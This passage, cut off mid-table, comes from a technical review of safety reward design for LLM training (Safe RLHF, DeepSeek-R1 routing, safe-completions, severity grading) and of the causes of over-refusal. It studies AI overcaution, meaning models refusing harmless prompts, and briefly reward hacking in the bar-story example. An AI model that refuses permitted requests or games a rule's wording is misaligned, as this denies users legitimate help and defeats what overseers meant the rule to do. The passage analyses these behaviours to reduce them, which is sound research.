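$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda\,(\bar C - c)$$

In the second and third rounds, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the limit $c$ was −3. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.08 and a multiplier of 4 rises to 5.5. If the average cost is −5, 2 below the limit, a multiplier of 4 falls to 2.9. This update gives safety more weight while the policy is too harmful and less once it is safe enough.

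If every cost were 5 points too high, the costs would fit the comparisons just as well, but the multiplier would keep rising for a policy that was already safe enough. The misplaced zero point alone would then make training push the policy towards refusing.

Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The three highest and two lowest weights improved one objective at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving multiplier. If the multiplier had settled at one value, a fixed weight equal to it would have given the same incentives from then on. So the benefit came either from changing the weight during training or from finding a value that was not among the seven tested.

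Dai and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and harmlessness improved much less. The yes/no labels were enough to separate the two groups, but the policy seems to have learned better when comparisons also ranked the answers within each group.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers to a set of prompts designed to test safety fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also judged the final model more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues did not report an over-refusal rate, but one of their examples suggests that it may have risen. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model listed some, and Dai and colleagues counted this as a successful attack. The third-round model declined to answer, which a student preparing for a debate might well call an over-refusal.

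Because the limit applies to an average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every answer but switched to the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version.

### DeepSeek-R1's routing

DeepSeek-AI avoided combining the two rewards within any one prompt. Its helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons and its safety reward model from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each general query belonged to one of the two datasets and earned only that dataset's reward:

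$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x, y) & \text{if } x \text{ is from the safety dataset} \\ R_{\text{helpful}}(x, y) & \text{if } x \text{ is from the helpfulness dataset} \end{cases}$$

An appendix gives a slightly different account, in which both reward models learned from ranked answers.

DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, labeled helpfulness by judging each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek-AI kept only the pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point, so the comparisons left out close calls, even though they were nominally the finer kind of label.

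Routing removes the hidden weighting that comes from adding labels on different scales. All the answers in a GRPO group respond to the same prompt, so they are all scored on safety or all on helpfulness. If DeepSeek-AI had multiplied every safety score by ten, dividing by the group's spread would have cancelled the change. The company also added small rewards for format and for keeping to one language, which would determine the advantage in any group whose main scores were tied.

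Routing also removes the reward for being helpful on safety prompts. If the question about parked cars is in the safety dataset, the flat refusal, the refusal with advice and the general overview should all get the same "safe" label. If it is in the helpfulness dataset, the only penalty for giving full, unsafe instructions comes from any tendency DeepSeek-V3 had to prefer safer answers.

What stops the policy from refusing every safety prompt and answering everything else is that one model has to handle both kinds. If it cannot tell them apart and a share $q$ of such prompts earn the safety reward, an answer's expected reward is

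$$q\,R_{\text{safety}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{helpful}}$$

This is a weighted sum, and the mix of prompts sets the weights. The appendix lists 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 harmlessness prompts for reinforcement learning, so $q$ would be about 0.15 if training used every prompt equally often. With the invented values for the five answers, full instructions would then earn 0.85 and the overview 0.75. The overview would earn more only if $q$ were above 0.23.

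These figures are rough, since GRPO rescales the rewards and a capable model can recognise many dangerous prompts. But the other problem then returns, because the policy can refuse the prompts it recognises without losing any reward for helpfulness.

DeepSeek-AI rates the finished model's safety as moderate, comparable to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with a separate risk control system. These ratings provide little evidence about routing because the company did not compare it with another rule.

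### Rewarding answers to harmless prompts

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* also uses routing, but with a graded safety score and an explicit reward for answering harmless prompts. Half of the training prompts were harmful and half harmless, and a tenth of the harmless ones were prompts from OR-Bench that only look dangerous. All the harmless prompts used the averaged reward described earlier, which favours helpful answers over refusals.

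On harmful prompts, the answer's reward was 1 minus the highest harmfulness score that a moderation classifier gave it in any category. The researchers also gave a "competing" reward, capped at 0.3, for harmful content in the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. They thought a model that had considered the harmful reading of a prompt would be better at recognising when the prompt was innocent. DeepSeek-AI instead scored the reasoning and the answer together for safety.

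The researchers first added the two rewards together. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts. The answers to harmless prompts also became less helpful. This is consistent with how tied rewards affect the advantage. Once the answers were about equally safe, differences in the reasoning could determine most of the advantage, despite the cap of 0.3.

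Next, they skipped the answers that already had the maximum safety score. This made the reasoning less harmful over time, which defeated the purpose of the competing reward. They succeeded when they calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer and applied each only to its own part of the text. This made the labels finer because each covered less text, although neither score gained any levels.

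The researchers tested the trained models on harmful prompts disguised by two kinds of attack and on harmless prompts from three over-refusal benchmarks. They combined the share of attacks resisted, $a$, with the share of harmless prompts answered, $b$, as $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$. The last two columns show how safe the models' final answers were on two sets of harmful prompts when the first few sentences of their reasoning were harmful and had been written for them.

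| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score | Answer safety, ClearHarm | Answer safety, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Safe answer and harmful reasoning, added | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Safe answer and harmful reasoning, scored separately | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

A model can get a fairly high combined score by doing well on only safety or only helpfulness. One that resisted every attack by refusing every prompt would score 0.71, so a gain of 0.02 could come from either safety or helpfulness. Each row also describes a single model, made by averaging the weights of four training runs, so it doesn't show how much the runs differed.

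All three models received rewards for answering harmless prompts, so the experiment is evidence about rewarding parts of a response separately. Measuring how much the reward for answering reduced over-refusal would require another model trained without that reward.

### The five answers under each rule

These systems differed in their models, data and judges as well as their rules, so their results are hard to compare. Applying each rule to the same five answers about parked cars isolates its effect. As before, A is a flat refusal, B a refusal with advice, C a general overview, D an overview with one detail too specific and E full instructions. The last column gives the share of overviews that a judge using yes/no labels would have to wrongly fail before B's expected reward exceeded C's.

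| Rule | Best answer, yes/no label | Best answer, graded label | Errors before B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | C | C | 40% |
| Product | C | C | 57% |
| Gate at 0.15, untagged prompt | C | D | 57% |
| Limit of 0.05 on average harm | C, with E 5% of the time | C, with D 17% of the time | 40% at $\lambda = 1$, 10% at $\lambda = 4$ |
| Safety alone (tagged or safety prompt) | A, B and C tie | A, B and C tie | Any |
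| Helpfulness alone (routing, other prompts) | E | E | Never |

The coarse label again causes no problem with a sum or product, though this depends partly on the weights. If the weight on safety is low enough, full instructions would be the best answer under a sum, whichever label the developers used.

Which answers pass the gate depends heavily on the label. With a yes/no label, the raters' rule determines which answers pass, and D fails. With a graded label, the developers choose the threshold, and D passes because its safety score of 0.7 is well above 0.15. A finer label therefore permits a less safe answer unless the developers also raise the threshold. The same would be true of GDPO's conditioned rewards if developers made helpfulness conditional on safety.

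The limit is also sensitive to how harm is labeled. In the table, harm is 1 minus the safety label, so a yes/no label counts D and E as equally harmful. A policy allowed to be unsafe 5% of the time then gains most by giving full instructions in those cases. With a graded label, D has a harm of only 0.3, and the policy gains slightly more by giving D one time in six.

Changing the multiplier has a similar effect. With the yes/no label, the best single answer switches from C straight to E when $\lambda$ falls below 0.30. With the graded label, D is the best answer when $\lambda$ is between 0.33 and 0.29, so as $\lambda$ falls, the best answer first includes one detail too many and then gives full instructions. That range is narrow because the example has only one intermediate answer. If a policy could write many answers of increasing severity, a graded cost would give training more chances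 to correct the policy before it reached the worst ones.

When safety alone determines the reward, extra levels do not separate the overview from the two refusals if all three are completely safe. Judges' errors matter most here, because even one wrong verdict in a thousand overviews would make B the better choice on average. A finer score could make this worse, because GRPO can magnify the difference even when a judge scores refusals only slightly higher than overviews.

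## Does grading safety by severity help?

A graded safety score let the overview with one detail too many (D) through Llama 2's gate, where a yes/no label would have stopped it. But grading also let training distinguish D from full instructions (E), and so correct a policy before it started giving the worst answers. Which effect matters more depends on what the grades mean and how heavily each one is penalized.

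Severity labels rank unsafe answers by how much harm they could do. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) defines three levels. Minor harm is slight and people can deal with it themselves, moderate harm needs a government or professional agency to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The annotation guide classes advice to beat up a classmate with an iron rod as minor harm, because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. A reward that penalised minor harm lightly would therefore penalise that advice lightly too.

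Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train a classifier for filtering conversations, not to build a reward. When they trained policies with Safe RLHF, the cost model still learned from yes/no safety labels.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI put severity into the reward when it trained GPT-5. The company's earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. One of them, o3, explained in detail how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

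Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the user's intent. The reward is a product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ and the helpfulness score $h$ both run from 0 to 1. An answer that follows the safety policy completely has $s = 1$, a severe or definite violation has $s = 0$, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. An answer has a high $h$ if it does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

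OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old version, the model had to refuse any prompt that sought instructions for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about car thieves' most effective strategies. The model may answer it only with a broad overview of commonly known methods, which is answer C in the parked-car example.

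To test the method, they trained two models with a recipe like the one for OpenAI's o4-mini. The models had the same architecture and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe-completions. They then sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and had each model answer every prompt four times. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

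The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear. It was about as safe as the other model on benign and malicious prompts, although slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on malicious ones.

On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and a useful alternative 3. A model can gain a point or two on malicious prompts by refusing as often as before and adding safety education or a useful alternative, so the large gain on those prompts is not evidence of less over-refusal. The small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are more relevant, because refusing those prompts is more likely to be a mistake.

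Human reviewers also compared two answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated the safety of each answer and chose the more helpful one, with ties allowed.

| Comparison | Model | Share rated safe | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| | Safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Released models | o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
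| | GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

In the controlled pair, safe-completions cut by a third the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. Reviewers also favoured the safe-completion model when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness and avoiding harm.

The most direct evidence on severity comes from the unsafe answers, whose harm a reasoning model graded on a four-level scale. Unsafe answers from the safe-completion models were generally less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the safety training may explain only part of the gap. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other on these prompts and about half a point more helpful.

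A graded reward should produce milder failures, because it scores a small violation higher than a serious one. But even the controlled comparison changed several things at once. The policy text was new. The supervised stage before reinforcement learning was also new, and it taught the model that it could give a partial answer instead of complying or refusing. The reward also gave credit for indirect help.

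Any of these could make answers more helpful or failures milder. A model that has learned to give high-level overviews will probably reveal less when it breaks the rules, whatever scale its reward uses. To isolate the effect of the severity scale, OpenAI would have had to train a third model with $s$ rounded to 0 or 1 and everything else unchanged.

### The five answers with graded safety

The next table uses the invented scores for the five answers to show how the scale alone can affect the results. It combines helpfulness with each kind of safety label, first by adding them and then by multiplying them, as OpenAI did.

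| Answer | Sum, yes/no | Sum, graded | Product, yes/no | Product, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Flat refusal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Refusal with advice | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C. General overview | **1.7** | **1.7** | **0.7** | **0.7** |
| D. One detail too specific | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| E. Full instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Only D's reward changes, and D now earns a higher reward than E under both rules. A policy that writes only Ds and Es would therefore learn to prefer the less harmful answer, which it could not learn from a yes/no label.

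D also now ranks above B, the refusal with advice. If a policy rarely writes a good overview, training with graded safety will push it towards an overview that says slightly too much, while a yes/no label would push it towards refusing. Developers who consider D unacceptable would see this as a loss of safety.

The exact grade also matters, because a lenient grade for small violations can make them the best strategy. With $s = 0.7$, D is worse than C, but with $s = 0.95$ it would be the best of the five answers under both rules, with a sum of 1.75 and a product of 0.76. The policy would then learn to add the extra detail every time.

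Graded safety does make refusing less attractive when the judge errs. Suppose the judge wrongly calls the overview a minor violation with probability $p$ and gives it 0.7 for safety instead of 1. Under multiplication, C's expected reward is

$$0.7(1-p) + 0.49p = 0.7 - 0.21p$$

Even if the judge makes this mistake every time, C earns 0.49 and B only 0.3, whereas with a yes/no label, B overtook C once the judge failed 57% of the overviews. If the safety and helpfulness scores are added instead, C's reward never falls below 1.4, still above B's 1.3. Grading by severity doesn't protect C if the judge mistakes overviews for severe violations, since C then gets 0 for safety, as it would with a yes/no label.

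With penalties, the benefit is smaller. If a minor violation costs −3 where a yes/no label would charge −10, and other answers earn their helpfulness, refusing is better when

$$0.7(1-p) - 3p < 0.3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.11$$

The threshold was 0.04 with the yes/no label. It would be 0.09 if one in ten of the judge's errors were a severe verdict, scored −10.

The improvement comes entirely from the smaller penalty for minor violations. If minor and severe violations both receive −10, the threshold stays at 0.04 however many levels the label has. A yes/no label with a penalty of −3 would also raise the threshold to 0.11, but full instructions would then receive only −3 as well. Extra levels make it possible to penalize minor violations lightly while still penalizing severe ones heavily.

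GRPO reduces this benefit further because it already shrinks large penalties. In the earlier group of four Bs and four Cs, reducing the penalty from −10 to −3 raises the threshold only from about 0.26 to 0.28. The product does better because a misjudged overview still scores higher than a refusal, and rescaling cannot reverse that order.

All of this assumes that the judge can recognise a minor violation, because the minor label is the one that would have to protect borderline answers. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their severity labels was worst at identifying minor harm, with an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.67 for severe harm and 0.81 for moderate harm. It found 47% of the minor cases, and 52% of its minor verdicts were correct.

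Developers can also set the rewards for a middle level badly. The first reward that Yao and colleagues used gave more points for refusing an ambiguous prompt than for answering it, which made the middle level itself a source of over-refusal. Their second reward kept ambiguous prompts as a separate level but subtracted 0.2 points for refusing them, which removed the incentive to refuse.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) instead varies the reward by type of prompt. A safe answer earns 1.5 points on a harmful prompt but only 0.5 on a sensitive one, where complying earns another point. If training simply adds these rewards, then on a sensitive prompt a safe answer that complies earns 1.5 points, an unsafe answer that complies earns 1.0, and a refusal earns 0.5. This discourages over-refusal, but it also rewards unsafe compliance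 more than refusal.

### Severity from ordered guidelines

People find severity hard to grade consistently, and collecting grades is expensive. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) derives severity from existing data without new human labels. Its Configurable Safety Reward Model reads a written safety policy along with the prompt and the answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be safe under that policy. The researchers taught the model about severity by keeping the answer fixed and changing the policy.

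For each category of harm, such as violence, a language model lists common kinds of violation and ranks them by severity. This ranking becomes a series of guidelines, in which the most lenient forbids only the worst kind of violation, the next forbids the worst two, and so on. A description of a fistfight might break only the strictest guidelines, while a description of severed limbs would break nearly all of them. The more lenient a guideline has to be to permit an answer, the more severe the answer is.

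The reward model then sees the same answer under two guidelines and learns to score it lower under the stricter one. If $g$ is the guideline and $r$ the log-odds that the answer is safe, the loss is the familiar Bradley–Terry formula:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y, g_{\text{lenient}}) - r(x, y, g_{\text{strict}})\big)$$

(The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would teach the reverse. The rewards it reports are higher under permissive guidelines, as the version here implies.)

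Language models do not always write the guideline they are asked for, and some supposedly stricter guidelines caught fewer unsafe answers than the lenient ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept a pair of guidelines only if they could be confident that the stricter one also caught more than 95% of the answers the lenient one caught. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85% were in the intended order.

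Their second technique adds invented rules that change whether a particular answer is allowed, which teaches the reward model to follow whatever policy it is given. The table shows what each technique contributed. The severity columns give the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly, and the F1 columns measure ordinary safe/unsafe verdicts. CoSApien tests policies written for particular organisations, such as a game developer or a book publisher.

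| Training | Severity, BeaverTails | Severity, Safe RLHF | F1, BeaverTails | F1, CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 58.3% | 66.1% | 0.898 | 0.824 |
| Ordered guidelines | 76.2% | 76.6% | 0.910 | 0.815 |
| Ordered guidelines and invented rules | 78.2% | 76.3% | 0.911 | 0.946 |

Ordered guidelines greatly improved the ranking of violations by severity but hardly changed the verdicts. The improvement on BeaverTails is unsurprising because Jiang and colleagues built that test with the same procedure as the training data. The Safe RLHF pairs are better evidence because human raters compared those answers. The ability to apply an unfamiliar policy came from the invented rules, not from grading by severity.

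The complete model also did well on two over-refusal benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.941 on XSTest and 0.831 on OR-Bench. LlamaGuard-3-8B, a guard model, scored 0.836 and 0.784, and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a judge, scored 0.905 and 0.630. Since these benchmarks contain only prompts, Jiang and colleagues put "Sure" before each prompt and had the models classify the result as if it were an answer. The scores therefore measure how well a reward model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, not how often a policy trained on its rewards would refuse.

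The closest evidence for that is an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each of the three as the safety reward. They multiplied safety by a separate helpfulness score, as OpenAI did. They trained with reward distillation, which uses a fixed set of answers, and with REINFORCE++, which keeps scoring new ones. The table averages their results over five organisations' policies, and its combined score is the safety of the answers multiplied by their helpfulness.

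| Method | Source of the safety reward | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | LlamaGuard | 0.70 | 4.83 | 3.31 |
| | Prompted Llama judge | 0.87 | 4.12 | 3.51 |
| | Configurable model | 0.88 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| REINFORCE++ | LlamaGuard | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| | Prompted Llama judge | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| | Configurable model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

Of the two weaker rewards, LlamaGuard produced a policy that was usually helpful but often broke the rules, while the prompted judge produced one that was usually safe but much less helpful. The combined score doesn't show this difference, since the two policies scored nearly the same under REINFORCE++.

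These failures have plausible causes besides coarse labels. LlamaGuard learned one fixed definition of safety and responds little to the safety policy it is given, so it could hardly teach a model the rules of an Arab book publisher or a game developer. The prompted judge responds to the policy but labels too many answers unsafe, and a model trained on its verdicts learns to be overcautious. All three rewards came from models that choose between "safe" and "unsafe", so the rewards did not differ in the number of safety levels.

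The configurable model had the highest combined score under every policy and with both training methods. But with REINFORCE++, its answers were less safe than the prompted judge's in all five cases. Its higher combined score there came from helpfulness, so a developer who cared mainly about safety might prefer the judge. The table may also contain a mistake, because LlamaGuard's three REINFORCE++ scores for language learning are identical to those for game development.

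Jiang and colleagues attribute the better balance to a reward that distinguishes degrees of violation. This is plausible, but the experiment compares the complete model with other models. Training a policy with the version that lacked ordered guidelines would have shown how much grading by severity contributed.

Jiang and colleagues also did not specifically study reward hacking, and they acknowledge that a policy might satisfy a rule's wording while giving users what the rule was meant to prevent. One of their examples comes close to this. The book publisher's rules say that friends who go for a drink should have coffee or juice and not visit a bar. Asked for a story about teenagers having fun in a bar, the policy trained with the configurable model wrote one set in a bar, where a bouncer checks identification and the teenagers have mocktails and "non-pork-related" snacks. Jiang and colleagues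 consider this the best of the three answers, but although it avoids serving alcohol, it breaks the rule against visiting a bar.

### When levels measure doubt instead of harm

Some safety labels have several levels that don't measure severity. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.5 million examples on a five-level scale to train guard models for images and text. They based the levels for requests and answers on verdicts from three existing guard models. An example went in the lowest level if all three models classified it as safe, in the highest if all three classified it as unsafe, and in one of the three middle levels if they disagreed.

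The researchers checked this scale against datasets that already had yes/no labels. The share of answers labelled unsafe was 6.6%, 29.8%, 48.5%, 76.9% and 96.6%, from the lowest level to the highest. The middle level therefore means that the answer has roughly even odds of being unsafe, not that it would do moderate harm. If all three guard models flag the extra detail in D as a violation, D belongs in the same level as E.

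Doubt and severity overlap. When people compared two examples whose levels differed by two or more, they judged the higher-level one riskier 80.2% of the time. For neighbouring levels the figure was 61.8%, and many of the remaining comparisons were ties.

Training on five levels instead of two raised the guard models' average F1 score across 11 tests from about 68 to about 78 for all three model sizes. Adding a component that treats the levels as ordered and spreads each label slightly over its neighbours raised it further, to between 80.4 and 81.2. The improvement is large, but the comparison was uneven. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained the two-level version only on examples on which all the judges agreed, discarding the three middle levels. Its lower score may therefore come from missing examples rather than coarse labels. A fairer test would have kept every example and marked each disputed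 one as safe or unsafe.

The probability that Lee and colleagues used as a reward also reflects uncertainty about whether an answer is harmful. An answer that is certain to do slight harm should get a high probability of being harmful, while one that might do great harm could get a moderate probability. A reward based on that probability would then favour the more dangerous answer.

Finer probabilities also don't help when a judge is confidently wrong. On a test with human labels, Lee and colleagues' judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two guard models, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, each missed about half of those 30 answers with similar confidence. Independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. Combining several judges into a five-level scale would therefore leave many of these answers near the safe end.

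*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) found that exact safety costs were no better than yes/no labels for training a filter to select safe examples, as the researchers had predicted. The study used recordings of simulated control tasks, not language models. The same filter was trained twice on the same 200 recordings, once with the exact safety cost of each recording and once with only a label for whether that cost exceeded a set limit. Safe and unsafe behaviour in these tasks differed in a few simple features, which the yes/no labels were enough to identify. The difference between a general overview and one with a single detail too many is subtler, so the result may not carry over to safety labels for text.

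## How much over-refusal has causes other than coarse labels?

A model might refuse to tell a locked-out driver how to open their car without a key because its harmful training prompts also mentioned locked cars. Grading its answers more finely may not help, since the mistake is in how it interprets the prompt. Several studies from 2026 trace over-refusal to causes like this. In one, changing only the harmless training prompts, while keeping the reward the same, cut refusals on one benchmark from 67% to 18%.

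### Harmless words that lead to refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training links refusal to everything in a harmful prompt, including the harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video may contain the harmless phrases "create a video" and "Can you help me". When a model is trained to refuse that request, it can also learn to refuse other requests that contain them. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

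To extract them, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt around those events. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the new prompt and repeated the extraction if it didn't answer.

Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that answered most harmful requests refused 3.6% of the triggers. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When helpful answers to benign prompts had 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. With the same weighting, it refused 45% of reworded triggers that dropped several of the original details. Refusals became rarer as the prompts became less like the harmful ones, as would be expected if the model had learned the cues.

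Safety training usually includes ordinary prompts with helpful answers to keep the model useful. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 such examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. They used both supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, and reinforcement learning, where a fixed rule checks whether an answer is harmful. The table gives results for the Llama 3 model. The first four benchmarks contain harmless prompts: ordinary questions (Koala), benign counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench), school mathematics (GSM8K) and prompts that look dangerous (OR-Bench-Hard). SorryBench contains harmful prompts.

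| Training | Benign data | Refusals, Koala | Refusals, JailbreakBench | Refusals, GSM8K | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmful requests not refused, SorryBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0% | 10% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning | Alpaca | 57.2% | 96% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning | Trigger-matched | 21.1% | 56% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 6.7% | 67% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
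| Reinforcement learning | Trigger-matched | 4.4% | 18% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

The two reinforcement learning rows matter most here because they share the same reward rule. Changing only the benign data lowered the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard by about 41 percentage points. But the model also stopped refusing another 17% of the harmful requests in SorryBench, so part of the improvement may come from refusing less in general.

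Another test suggests that the data's similarity matters more than its amount. When Xue and colleagues built the benign examples from loosely reworded triggers, the fine-tuned model refused 60.3% of Koala prompts, slightly more than with Alpaca.

Xue and colleagues' Alpaca baseline was unusually bad, refusing nearly all prompts, which makes their method's improvement look larger. Lu and colleagues also mixed Alpaca examples with refusals, but their three models refused between 28% and 66% of 1,319 OR-Bench prompts. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but it did so in only two of the 20 comparisons they report. They also count refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss many partial refusals.

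### How a correct refusal affects other prompts

Models may still refuse borderline prompts after developers add similar prompts with helpful answers to the training data. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask why this happens when every training label is correct.

Their explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a training example gives the direction in which the model's parameters should change to fit that example better or worse. Because all examples share the same parameters, a step that makes the model refuse a harmful prompt can also change its answer to a harmless one. For a harmless prompt $x$, let $m$ be the model's preference for refusing:

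$$m = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

If $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ are the gradients of the loss for those two responses, a small step of size $\eta$ along the average gradient of the harmful examples, $\bar g$, changes the preference by about

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}},\ \bar g \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two gradients point in more similar directions. If the harmful gradient resembles the gradient for refusing the harmless prompt more than the gradient for answering it, $\Delta m$ is positive. An increase of 0.1 would raise the odds of refusing rather than answering by about 11%.

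In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradient did resemble the refusal gradient more. The gradients of the harmful examples also pointed in similar directions, so they added up, while those of benign and borderline examples were more scattered. Chen, Hao and colleagues note that refusals are often highly repetitive, which would help explain this.

They also plotted the model's internal representations of the prompts. Harmful and borderline prompts were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. This is weaker evidence because the plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in a plot may still be separable in the full space.

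Lu and colleagues reached a similar explanation by measuring how strongly training on one prompt affects the first word of the answer to another. Training on toxic prompts strongly affected answers to prompts that only looked toxic, and vice versa, and this hardly changed during safety training. Early in training, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even an ordinary request to describe a hurricane.

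### Separating the prompts before teaching refusal

If similarity between prompts causes over-refusal, reducing that similarity should help. Lu and colleagues added a stage called contrastive refinement before ordinary safety training. They sorted prompts into two groups, 500 toxic and 250 that only looked toxic. Training then pulled together the model's representations of prompts from the same group and pushed apart those from different groups, most strongly for the pairs that were hardest to separate. This stage acted on a middle layer and left the later layers unchanged.

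The safety training that followed was standard, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. The table compares this with safety training alone and with a version that added the borderline prompts directly to the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Training | Prompts answered, OR-Bench | Prompts answered, OKTest | Safe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety training | 72% | 75% | 72% |
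| | Borderline prompts added | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety training | 34% | 87% | 95% |
| | Borderline prompts added | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 71% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety training | 59% | 89% | 93% |
| | Borderline prompts added | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 85% | 92% | 91% |

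Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal more than adding the borderline prompts did, while keeping safety nearly the same or better. But it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%. It also substantially reduced the measured similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts, as the explanation requires.

The new stage taught the model to classify prompts before it learned to refuse some of them. It used its own yes/no label, marking each prompt as toxic or only seemingly toxic, so over-refusal fell without any label gaining extra levels.

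Chen, Hao and colleagues got weaker results when they applied contrastive refinement to three models that had already had safety training. It beat plain fine-tuning on only 7 of 15 over-refusal comparisons. Their own method, GOAL, did better. Like contrastive refinement, GOAL separates harmful and borderline prompts, but it also removes from the borderline examples' gradients any part along the main directions of the harmful gradients.

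Llama-2-7B-Chat initially answered 26.5% of the harmless prompts in the OR-Bench-Hard test. Plain fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of them borderline prompts with helpful answers, raised this to 66.0%, and GOAL raised it to 77.0%, so most of the gain came from the extra examples. Safety on JailbreakBench stayed at 96% throughout. For Gemma-7B, however, plain fine-tuning lowered the rate from 62.3% to 58.1%, while GOAL raised it to 70.1%.

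Each half of GOAL also worked alone on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with rates of 72.0% for the gradient change and 69.0% for the separation. This supports the general explanation but doesn't test the formula directly. GOAL changes the gradients of the borderline examples and leaves those of the harmful examples unchanged, so the push towards refusing that the formula describes remains.

### Interference inside the reward model

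In reinforcement learning, a preference for refusing can also come from the reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both. Both kinds of label had the same granularity, since each recorded only which of two answers was better. The table shows how often the models preferred the right answer on XSTest, where guessing would score 50%.

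| Trained on | Prompts the model should refuse | Prompts the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
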